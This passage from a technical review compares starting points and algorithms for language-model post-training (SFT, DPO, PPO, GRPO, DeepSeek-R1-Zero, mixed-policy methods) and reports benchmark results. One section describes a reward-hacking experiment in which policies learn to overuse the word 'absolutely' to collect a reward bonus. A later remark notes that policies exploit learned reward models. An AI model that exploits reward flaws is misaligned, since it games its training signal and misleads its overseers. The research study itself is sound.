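Qwen scored almost 7 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 when preference training started from the base model than when it started from the Instruct model, and it scored equally well on general knowledge from all three starting points. On creative writing, the models that started from base scored far lower than the others. SFT alone had raised Llama's creative writing score from 30.2 to 75.2, while RLHF from the base model raised it only to 47.5, so most of Llama's writing score came from the demonstrations.

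The reason the gap is so much smaller for Qwen is uncertain. Given the same introduction and no training, Qwen's base model scored 63.2 on MMLU-Redux and 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2, while Llama's scored 36.6 and 1.7. Qwen's better starting point probably gave RL more usable attempts to reinforce. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that Qwen had already had more tuning aimed at such benchmarks, which they say could explain why Llama starts behind Qwen and overtakes it during RL. But in ordinary RLHF, Llama overtook Qwen only from the warm start. It stayed well behind when training began from the base models, and was ahead throughout when training began from the Instruct models.

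The reasoning trace added between 3 and 8 points to the final score from every start, and it added most for the Instruct models. Llama's warm-started model finished 3.7 points behind its Instruct model without the trace and 8.6 points behind with it. For Qwen, the gap grew from 0.8 to 4.5 points, so the trace did not replace earlier training. After training with the trace, Llama's base model outscored the released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the chat average, 15.6 to 10.1, and Qwen's base model outscored its released Instruct version, 29.0 to 23.1. RLHF without the trace only brought each base model level with the released Instruct version. These comparisons make training from the base model look less demanding than it is, because the reward model had already been trained on a lot of preference data.

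### Other differences between the starts

The warm start gives the policy Gemini's knowledge and style as well as a format, and Gemini is a much stronger model than either student. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with responses from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. SFT then gave a chat average of 8.2 and RLHF raised it to 33.2, about the same as with Gemini. So the result doesn't depend on one teacher, but both teachers were stronger than the student. A warm start on the base model's own best responses, similar to Anthropic's context distillation, would show how much the format contributes by itself.

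A model can also learn from demonstrations without imitation learning. *RLSR* (2025) rewards the policy for responses close in meaning to the demonstrated ones. With a Llama 8B model, this beat SFT on the same data on 12 of 18 benchmarks with one dataset and 16 of 18 with another. With Qwen-32B and the second dataset, it beat SFT on only 9 of 18. A comparison between a base start and a warm start therefore depends partly on whether the base model is given the demonstrations in some other form, which it was not in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment.

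The Instruct starts also complicate the comparison. The Llama version had already been trained on more than 25 million examples, according to Bhaskar and colleagues, in the kind of pipeline that includes preference training. The extra SFT then raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 10.1 to 18.5 on the chat average but lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 23.1 to 17.1. No run applied RL directly to a released Instruct model, which is what many developers would do. For Qwen in particular, 31.8 may understate what an Instruct start can reach.

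The learning rate also differed between runs, at 3 × 10⁻⁷ for those that started from Instruct models and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the others, so each step changed the Instruct models less. The paper gives only one score per setting, with no measure of variation, so the 0.8-point difference between Qwen's warm-started and Instruct models after RLHF could be noise.

The judges' scores are somewhat suspect, because a policy trained against one model of human preferences may learn habits that other such models also overrate. A blind human evaluation covered 50 WildBench prompts and three models: the warm-started Llama after RL, with and without the trace, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The evaluators preferred the version with the trace to the version without it in 62% of comparisons. They preferred the 70B model to the version without the trace in 60% of comparisons, although the automatic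 judge had scored the 70B model far lower, 16.3 to 33.2. A 60–40 split over 50 prompts could be chance, but it does not support the automatic ranking. The human evaluation did not compare the three starting points.

### Equal steps and unequal progress

The base models may have needed longer RL training. In a separate test on the warm-started Llama with reasoning traces, the chat average rose from 32.1 with 2,000 RL prompts to 33.8 with 4,000 and 35.4 with 8,000, so even a warm-started model was still improving. The paper does not include a longer run from a base model.

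The KL penalty was too weak to keep any policy close to its starting point, so it can't explain why the base models finished lower. Bhaskar and colleagues showed this while studying reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward. They gave the warm-started Llama models a bonus of 6.81, half a standard deviation of the reward, for any response containing the word "absolutely".

| Training step | Responses with the word, no trace | Responses with the word, with trace |
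|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

Going from 3% to 95% takes at least 3.1 nats of KL divergence. At a weight of 0.001, the penalty is about 0.003, which is negligible compared with the bonus. The best policy would therefore be nearly the same for every starting model, provided each one gave good answers some probability. This means the base models' lower scores come from the training process, either because 120 steps were too few or because good answers were too rare in their samples. A longer run would fix the first problem but might not fix the second.

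The choice of reward model mattered as much as the starting model. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced Skywork with ArmoRM, a weaker reward model, ordinary RLHF raised the warm-started Llama only from 7.1 to 8.8, slightly below what the base model reached with Skywork. With a newer version of Skywork, the warm-started model reached 33.1. The prompts also mattered. In training with reasoning traces, prompts sampled at random from Tülu 3, many of them math problems or attempts to break safety rules, gave a chat average of 25.5 instead of 35.4.

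### The algorithm matters most from a base model

Bhaskar and colleagues also trained each start with PPO and with a version of DPO. The scores are chat averages without a reasoning trace.

| Start | Before training | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | −28.4 | −24.0 | 7.3 | 9.8 |
| Llama warm-started | 7.1 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 32.1 |
| Llama Instruct plus SFT | 18.5 | 26.1 | 37.4 | 35.8 |
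| Qwen base | −19.8 | 0.9 | −22.0 | 23.5 |
| Qwen warm-started | 12.0 | 19.0 | 26.5 | 31.0 |
| Qwen Instruct plus SFT | 17.1 | 21.3 | 28.6 | 31.8 |

After SFT, every algorithm improved every model by at least 4 points. When the algorithms were applied directly to the base models, the results ranged from a small decline to a gain of 43 points.

DPO was weak here, probably because its preference pairs came from eight responses that the starting model wrote before training. A base model therefore learned only to prefer one poor answer to another. GRPO kept sampling as the policy improved, so its later comparisons were between better answers.

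PPO's results are harder to explain. It did almost as well as GRPO from Llama's base model but barely changed the performance of Qwen's, with or without a reasoning trace. Damage to the policy from an untrained critic doesn't readily explain the difference, because it should have affected Llama too. Bhaskar and colleagues describe both DPO and PPO as ineffective for base models compared with GRPO, but this understates PPO's results with Llama.

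### Earlier attempts to skip SFT

Most earlier tests used offline DPO, and they suggested that preference training needs SFT first. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, fine-tuned the base model Mistral 7B in four ways:

1. DPO alone
2. SFT alone, on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5
3. the same SFT, then more SFT on the top-rated responses in the preference data
4. the same SFT, then DPO

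Without SFT, the model learned nothing from the preference data and performed terribly. The data covered 64,000 prompts, each with four responses written by other models and rated by GPT-4. For each prompt, DPO compared the highest-rated response with a random one of the other three. A base model seldom writes anything like these polished assistant answers, so DPO ran into the coverage problem that Song and colleagues describe. The failure is therefore stronger evidence about offline pairs than about preferences in general.

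*Insights into Alignment* (2024) used the same base model and preference data. On dialogue, DPO and a related method, IPO, scored below an SFT model, while KTO and CPO scored about the same as it. The paper concludes that KTO and CPO don't require SFT. But matching a model trained only by imitation is weak evidence for this, since preference training is meant to improve on such a model. CPO's loss also contains an imitation term for the preferred response, so it still trains the model to imitate.

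*ORPO* (2024) makes the combination explicit. Its method trains a base model in one stage, with no reference model, on the loss

$$L=L_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right),\qquad \text{odds}(y)=\frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)},$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $P(y)$ is a response's probability per token, averaged geometrically. The first term imitates the preferred response, and the second widens its lead over the rejected one. If the model gives the preferred response 0.5 per token and the rejected one 0.4, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the second term is $0.51\lambda$. The two Mistral models trained this way scored 7.23 and 7.32 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation that GPT-4 grades. Zephyr, with separate SFT and DPO stages, scored 7.34. A separate first stage was thus unnecessary for a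 good score, but a supply of good responses to imitate was still part of the recipe.

A model labelled "Base" in this literature may already have had SFT. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced another method without a reference model, compares "Base" and "Instruct" settings, but its Base setting applies SFT on a public dialogue dataset before preference training, which makes it a warm start in this report's terms. The Instruct setting starts from a released assistant and uses preference pairs sampled from that assistant, so the two settings differ in data as well as model. The best hyperparameters can also differ. With Llama-3-Instruct, for example, SimPO worked better with its reward scale $\beta$ as high as 10. Using the same hyperparameters for every starting model may therefore favour one of them.

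*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) applied Zephyr's pipeline to the Base and Instruct versions of Llama-3-8B. DPO plus an imitation loss raised the average score on eight academic tests by 4.4 points to 59.5 when training started from Base, and by 1.7 points to 64.2 when it started from Instruct. The gap narrowed from about 7 points to 5. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, the gap shrank from 16 points to 3, partly because the Instruct version lost 2.6 points. Bhaskar and colleagues later found the same pattern with GRPO, with the weaker starting model gaining more but remaining behind.

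### How much SFT is enough

A developer can also choose something between a full SFT stage and none. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of training examples between demonstrations and preference pairs. They ran more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments on base models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with budgets of up to 20,000 examples. The tasks were summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics.

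With fewer than 1,000 examples, using all of them for SFT worked best. With more, the best mixture usually gave the larger share to preference data. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT. But without any SFT, offline DPO on a base model brought little or no improvement to the smaller models on any task. Larger models eventually improved at summarization and instruction following, but only modestly at mathematics.

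Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT demonstrations fixed most of this problem, improving results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 15 to 20%. On instruction following, the benefit grew more gradually.

To find out why, Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 of the responses to GSM8K problems. The base model often gave a bare answer even when told to work step by step. After preference training on 10,000 pairs, it did some multistep reasoning, but it still didn't follow the required format and its answers were not much better. Replacing 1,000 of those pairs with demonstrations got the responses into the right format before DPO began. The reference model partly explains this, because a base model rarely reasons in steps and every stepwise solution therefore departs far from it. Lowering $\beta$ helped the base model slightly, which is consistent with this explanation.

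Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o and paid 0.23 cents for each demonstration and 0.11 cents for each preference label. A mix of 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 preference labels would therefore cost about \$12, against \$11 for 10,000 labels, so price was no reason to leave the demonstrations out. Their experiments used offline methods, models under 10 billion parameters and LoRA, a memory-saving form of fine-tuning. The results do not apply directly to GRPO, which made much better use of a base model in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment.

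### When the start affects only the speed

A run that starts from a base model can catch up when that model already makes reasonable attempts at the task. Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering*, trained models to work out why a user is asking a question and to answer accordingly. A judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored each answer against a list of points that mattered to that user. The reward also penalized answers too close to a generic one. Each model trained for 200 steps with DAPO's algorithm. The table gives the judge's average score on test questions, from 0 to 1.

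| Model | Untrained, base | Untrained, Instruct | After RL, base | After RL, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.416 | 0.383 | 0.457 | 0.450 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.536 | 0.546 | 0.575 or 0.585 | 0.579 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.526 | 0.519 | 0.607 | 0.595 |

Amirizaniani and colleagues write that the Instruct versions generally finish slightly ahead, by about 2% on average, but their tables do not support this. The base versions of Qwen and Mistral finished ahead, and the result for Gemma depends on which of two printed scores for its base model is correct. It is safer to conclude that the base and Instruct versions finished about level. The claim about speed is more plausible, since the Instruct models began training with higher rewards and levelled off sooner.

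The untrained columns suggest why the final scores were so close. With a simple prompt, the base models already answered these questions about as well as the Instruct models, so RL had almost no gap to close. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment, the base models began 37 to 47 points behind the Instruct starts. (Both studies let a model judge the answers, but here the same judge supplied the training reward and the test score, which could hide differences that other readers would notice.)

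On more specialized tasks, a better starting model often led to a better final result, though the rewards in these studies came largely from programs rather than preferences. *TableMind* (2025) trained a system that answers questions about tables by writing and running code. The run that started from an Instruct model earned more reward throughout training than the run that started from a base model, and levelled off higher. *PEARL* (2026) trained models to turn written problems into mathematical programs for an optimization solver. RL from Qwen3-8B-Base was unstable and gave poor results. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, extra SFT before RL left the overall average almost unchanged (69.6, compared with 70.4 without it) but raised the score on one benchmark, MAMO-C, from 64.0 to 76.6.

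An instruction-tuned model can also be a cold start if the task needs a format it has rarely produced. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to write formal models of business processes. Without SFT on such process models, RL from the instruction-tuned version settled at 0.664 for correct syntax, below every run that began with SFT. It reached 0.885 on a measure that rewards simple, readable process models, because it could already write simply. The paper attributes the syntax failure to groups of samples that were all about equally poor, so comparing samples within a group yielded little except noise. The useful test for a developer is therefore whether some of the starting model's own samples on the actual task are clearly better than others, which can't be inferred from the label "base" or "Instruct".

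## Reasoning training with and without a supervised stage

Reasoning training needs a starting policy that sometimes gives a correct answer in a form the checker can read. Training therefore usually began with SFT on worked solutions. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that a large base model could learn to reason without that stage.

### RL straight from a base model

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A fixed prompt introduced a conversation between a user and an assistant. It asked for the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another, but gave no advice on how to reason. Each training step then ran as follows:

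1. The policy wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in mathematics, coding or logic.
2. A program rewarded each answer for being correct and, with equal weight, for using the tags.
3. GRPO compared the 16 answers to each question and updated the policy.

DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model here, because it had found that policies exploit such models in large-scale training. Training for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

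DeepSeek-R1-Zero's single-answer success rate on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The answers grew longer during training, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. At one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. Accuracy and length both jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

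The starting rate of 15.6% helps explain why this worked. If the policy solves a problem 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 attempts contains both successes and failures about 93% of the time. This is only a rough guide to the training set, because an average can hide many problems that the model never solves. The KL penalty was also weak. It had a weight of 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's movement without tying it to the base model.

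R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one solution. DeepSeek suggests that the mixing may come from the base model's training text, which is mostly in those two languages. The reward depended on the answer and the tags, so it did not discourage mixing. Training only on reasoning problems also left the model weak at writing and open-ended questions.

### What the warm start changed

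DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four stages, and named the intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3:

1. SFT on thousands of solutions in a readable, conversational style produced Dev1.
2. RL on reasoning problems produced Dev2. An extra reward equalled the share of words in the intended language.
3. SFT on filtered model answers, together with writing and other general data, produced Dev3. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, puts this dataset at about 800,000 samples.
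4. A further 1,700 steps of RL on reasoning and general requests produced R1. DeepSeek used learned preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

The scores in the table are percentages. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, LiveCodeBench tests programming, IF-Eval tests instruction following, and AlpacaEval 2 tests chat.

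| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Training on a few thousand demonstrations raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0% and made it far better at following instructions than R1-Zero ever was. Most of the later improvement on AlpacaEval came in the last stage, which included preference rewards.

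The closest comparison here of RL with and without a warm start is between R1-Zero and Dev2. R1-Zero did better on AIME, CNMO and GPQA, and Dev2 did better on programming and instruction following. Even the finished R1 scored below R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA. DeepSeek argues that SFT can limit exploration, because human solutions often leave out the checking and reflection that a model could learn from. But the table can't show whether the warm start reduced R1's reasoning ability, because the two runs differed in other ways. Late in training, R1-Zero's answers could run to 65,536 tokens, while the limit in the RL that produced Dev2 was 32,768. Dev2 was also trained with the language reward, which DeepSeek found slightly lowers performance. The gap on AIME 2024 is only about one problem, since the test has 30.

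### How raw a base model is

R1-Zero skipped SFT, but *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that its base model had already seen many reasoning traces in pretraining, because the corpus of ordinary web pages and e-books included a large amount of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages also contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add these deliberately, but the base model could still learn from them.

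Zichen Liu and colleagues examined base models before any RL in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). They found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced some of the self-correction that R1-Zero became known for. Qwen2.5 base models answered mathematics questions well without a prompt template, and the Qwen2.5-Math models did better that way than with the usual worked examples in the prompt. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions joined to their answers, which would mean the models had already had something close to SFT despite being called base models.

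This makes it harder to measure how much RL achieved. For example, a base model might solve 50% of problems when given the bare question but only 10% with an unfamiliar template. If RL with that template raises its accuracy to 60%, the gain looks like 50 points, but 40 of those only restore accuracy the model lost because of the template.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) examines why Qwen and Llama respond so differently to RL. The researchers gave small models from both families the same RL training on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved far more. Before training, it was more likely to check results, abandon a failing approach, set intermediate goals and work backwards from the target. When the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on solutions that showed these habits, RL brought it to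 Qwen's level. Solutions with the same habits but wrong answers worked about as well. Llama had therefore lacked the habits for RL to reinforce, and whether the solutions it copied were correct mattered much less. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between two finished models, because the researchers changed the behaviour themselves, but it comes from one game and very small models.

Llama can also improve without SFT. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), Weihao Zeng and colleagues ran RL on ten base models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and most became more accurate. They had to adapt the training to the model, in particular by relaxing the format reward and choosing problems of suitable difficulty. A strict format reward can penalize correct answers from a weak model that has not yet learned to present them properly. In *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang,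 Jia and colleagues draw on this work to advise choosing the base model together with the tasks and the reward.

### A faulty baseline for SFT

A developer can also mix imitation and RL in one run instead of finishing SFT first. Several such mixed-policy methods appeared in 2025:

- LUFFY adds expert solutions to the policy's own answers in GRPO.
- ReLIFT alternates RL with SFT on problems the policy fails.
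- SRFT combines both losses in every batch.
- Prefix-RFT gives the policy the beginning of an expert solution to complete.
- HPT uses SFT when every attempt at a problem fails, and GRPO otherwise.

Papers on mixed-policy methods reported better results than SFT followed by RL. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of this apparent advantage to two software bugs that weakened the SFT baselines.

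The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training on many processors. To save memory, it splits each batch into micro-batches and should add up their gradients before changing the weights. When the optimizer ran on the CPU, it received only the gradients from the first micro-batch, so with four micro-batches, three quarters of the examples had no effect on the weights.

The smaller bug was in how OpenRLHF, a training framework, averaged the loss. It averaged within each mini-batch and then across mini-batches, so each token in a mini-batch with 1,000 response tokens would count four times as much as a token in one with 4,000.

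Fixing both bugs raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average SFT score on six tests from 48.3 to 54.0, and fixing the optimizer alone raised it to 53.4. Training in verl, a separately written framework, gave 53.8, which supports the corrected figure. The mixed methods ran in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, so the optimizer bug affected only the baseline they were compared with. SRFT's baseline had a different problem, a learning rate one tenth of the usual one. Limozin and colleagues got 48.3 when they reproduced it, and 5.5 points more with the standard settings.

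Training for the main comparison used about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, followed by 500 steps of GRPO. The Qwen column gives the average score on six mathematics tests, and the Llama column gives the average on five.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 21.5 |
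| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 17.0 |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 48.8 | 15.6 |
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3 | 14.4 |

SFT followed by RL beat the best mixed method by 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 on Llama. Limozin and colleagues attribute the larger gap on Llama to its pretraining, which contained little mathematical reasoning. When RL began after SFT, the training reward was about 60% on Llama and above 80% on Qwen. On Llama, the mixed methods LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and never passed 30%, so their policies had few successes to learn from for most of the run.

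That strong start also made a short RL stage worthwhile. Fifty steps at a higher learning rate brought Qwen to 55.6, using just over half the computation of LUFFY and less than half that of ReLIFT.

RL also repaired some damage outside mathematics. After SFT, Qwen scored 24.6% on GPQA Diamond, about what guessing among four options would give. Subsequent RL on mathematics alone raised its score to 40.6%. SRFT's reported average on three non-mathematical tests was still higher, though, at 62.5 compared with 59.9.

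Limozin and colleagues tested only two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and only on mathematics. They could not confirm the SFT settings behind ReLIFT and HPT. They note that a mixed method might still help if it started from a properly trained SFT model, which none of the original papers tried. The Llama figures for SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT come from those methods' own papers, which used a simpler prompt, so the training method may not explain all of the 22-point margin over HPT.

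The main comparison does not include GRPO run directly on the base model. The results are good evidence for completing SFT before RL instead of mixing the two, but they can't show that SFT is better than skipping it, as R1-Zero did.

### When a higher SFT score misleads

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, included runs without SFT, and the outcome depended on the model. Starting from Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, they trained hundreds of models with different amounts and kinds of SFT, then ran GRPO and measured average success on seven mathematics tests. The experiments took more than a million GPU hours.

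With more SFT examples, Mistral improved both before and after RL. Qwen3 improved a lot before RL, but its final score stayed about the same. When Kang and colleagues repeated the same examples for more passes, Qwen3's final score fell, even though it had scored far above the base model after SFT. In some cases, a model with a better SFT score ended up substantially worse after RL than the base model trained directly with RL.

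Mistral's SFT score kept rising for up to four passes over the data, but its score after RL levelled off after two. In most experiments, two passes over half the examples gave better scores than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. Training on only the shortest solutions raised the SFT score faster than training on a random selection, but led to a significantly lower score after RL. Short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so they are easy to imitate, but the model learns less from them.

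Kang and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict the result without running RL. They tried pass@64 and the loss on held-out demonstrations. The table shows how well each predicted the models' ranking by score after RL, as a rank correlation where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Single-answer score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
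| Number of examples and passes | Llama | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

The single-answer score is still informative, since its correlation is 0.7 or more. Its failures matter most when a developer is choosing between a few good candidates. Developers can't use held-out loss to compare different datasets, because a model has a lower loss on text that resembles its training set.

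Predicting final scores is harder than predicting their order. When Mistral was trained with different numbers of examples and passes, held-out loss explained 79% of the variation in final scores, pass@64 explained 57%, and the single-answer score explained 29%. The uncertainty was large, at 26 percentage points for held-out loss and 32 for pass@64, so this is only weak evidence that held-out loss is the better predictor of the two.

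Pass@64 works as a predictor because RL mostly turns occasional successes into regular ones. To estimate it, Kang and colleagues drew $n=256$ answers to each problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and used

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers chosen at random are all wrong. With 4 correct answers out of 256, pass@1 is 1.6%, but pass@64 is 69%. A model that gets none of the 256 right scores zero on both. Two checkpoints with nearly the same pass@1 can therefore differ widely in how many problems are useful for RL.

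The evidence for these predictors is narrower than the size of the study suggests. The numerical tests used two Instruct models, which had already been post-trained before the SFT. Qwen3 served only as an illustration. Kang and colleagues also report the best result from at least four RL runs and several checkpoints, which may favour recipes with more variable results. They tested only mathematics and GRPO.

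Their finding does fit Ouyang and colleagues' decision to start InstructGPT's RL from lightly trained SFT models with low held-out loss.

### Thirty-two passes over the same data

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested much more repetition. They fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a base model whose pretraining data excluded the test problems, for either 2 or 32 passes over the same mathematics solutions, then ran the same GRPO training on both models. The table also includes a repaired version of the 32-pass model and a model trained with DFT, a modified SFT loss. The "other" columns average three tests of science and general knowledge.

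| Start | Mathematics before RL | Mathematics after RL | Other before RL | Other after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 10.8 | 20.0 | 7.4 | 14.1 |
| 32 passes | 11.8 | 17.5 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| DFT | 11.7 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 12.1 |
| 32 passes, repaired | 8.1 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 15.3 |

The 32-pass model was slightly better before RL and clearly worse afterwards. Its training loss had fallen to 0.002, and its next-token entropy, a measure of randomness, averaged 0.024 nats, compared with 0.184 after 2 passes. Over a 200-token answer, 0.024 nats per token adds up to about 4.8 nats, equivalent to choosing among 120 equally likely answers. At 0.184 nats per token, the equivalent number of answers is about $10^{16}$. When a policy varies so little, the answers in a GRPO group will often all get the same reward, which leaves no differences to learn from.

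Liu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity, meaning that RL can no longer easily change the model. The 32-pass model had larger gradients during RL, but its weights changed less and its reward improved less.

Their repair, Rejuvenation, first averages the over-trained model's weights equally with the base model's. It then finds the neurons that contribute most to the over-trained model's overconfident choices and resets them to their base values. The repaired model had the lowest scores in the table before RL and nearly the highest in mathematics afterwards. Averaging alone brought the mathematics score to 19.3, so the neuron reset added little to that score.

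On mathematics, rejuvenation did no better than stopping training after 2 passes. It did better on the other tests, but nearly all of those scores are below chance, so they probably reflect how often the model gave a readable answer as much as what it knew. Rejuvenation looks most useful to someone who has an over-trained checkpoint and the original base model but no earlier checkpoint.

A second experiment, with Qwen3-8B on simulated customer service, gives weaker support. After RL, the over-trained model completed 70.3% of retail tasks, against 78.3% for the moderately trained one, but it did better on airline tasks, 19.9% to 16.1%. In Liu and colleagues' table, the repaired model completed 77.0% of retail tasks, slightly fewer than the moderately trained one. Liu and colleagues nevertheless write that the repaired model matched or beat the moderately trained one on both sets of tasks,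 and that the over-trained model trailed on both.

### Stopping by diversity

If SFT fails as a preparation when it removes variety, a developer could stop it while the model's answers are still varied, as Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*. They found that the checkpoint with the best test score often did not give the best result after RL, because the model had moved too far from the base model even before ordinary overfitting began. They track entropy and self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's answers overlap. In their mathematics experiments, the checkpoints with the most diverse answers consistently led to better results after RL.

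They also propose Adaptive Early-Stop Loss (AESL), which adapts during training and improved on early stopping alone. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, explain this kind of method as giving more weight to the tokens the model is still unsure of than to the rest of the solution. Tokens it has already learned then receive little further training, which leaves more of the base model's distribution intact.

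Diversity can't be the only criterion, because varied output can still be nonsense. Three checkpoints from Liu and colleagues' experiment show this problem. The last column adds each checkpoint's single-answer score to the extra success measured from taking several samples of each answer.

| SFT before RL | Entropy | MATH-500, one answer | MATH-500, several answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 0.281 | 9.7 | 23.4 |
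| Moderate (2 passes) | 0.184 | 15.2 | 30.5 |
| Excessive (32 passes) | 0.024 | 15.8 | 27.0 |

Entropy would select the undertrained model, and single-answer score would select the overtrained one. The score over several answers selects the moderately trained model, which scored 25.7 on the same test after RL, compared with 22.0 for the overtrained model. This agrees with Kang and colleagues, though three checkpoints of one model are limited evidence. Entropy takes much less compute to measure than pass@64, so it may be most useful as a warning. Zhang and colleagues describe a proposal to use it this way, by rejecting checkpoints with very low entropy before RL and watching the first steps of training closely.

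### Changing the SFT loss

Other researchers change what SFT rewards, so that the last checkpoint is already a good start. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites the imitation gradient as a policy gradient. For a demonstrated solution $y^*$,

$$\nabla L_{\text{SFT}}=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

The SFT gradient has the form of a REINFORCE gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else, except that the reward is divided by $\pi_\theta$, the probability the model gives the demonstration. If that probability is 0.01, the reward is multiplied by 100. The paper attributes much of SFT's poor generalization to this division.

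Its method, DFT, cancels the factor by multiplying each token's loss by the token's own probability $p$. Ordinary SFT raises the score of a demonstrated token in proportion to $1-p$, and DFT in proportion to $p(1-p)$. At $p=0.9$ the two are nearly equal, 0.1 and 0.09. At $p=0.01$ they are 0.99 and 0.0099, so DFT has almost no effect on tokens the model rates as very unlikely. This protects the model's existing behaviour, but it also makes SFT slow to learn rare behaviour, the same weakness that makes RL need a warm start. Yu and colleagues similarly object that such losses suppress learning of unfamiliar facts. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, DFT followed by RL did slightly better on mathematics than 32 passes of ordinary SFT, but worse than 2 passes.

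PEAR, the method in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), weights each demonstrated token according to the tokens that follow it. During RL the policy has to finish each solution itself, so a demonstrated step is useful only if the policy could plausibly continue from there to the correct answer. For example, two steps might be equally likely under the policy, but the next three demonstrated tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 after the first step and 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05 after the second. The products are 0.50 and 0.0045, so a simple version of the weighting would count the first step about 110 times as heavily. PEAR itself uses the ratio between the policy's probabilities and those of the model that wrote the demonstrations, and discounts tokens further ahead. Weighting each token by its own ratio alone worked less well.

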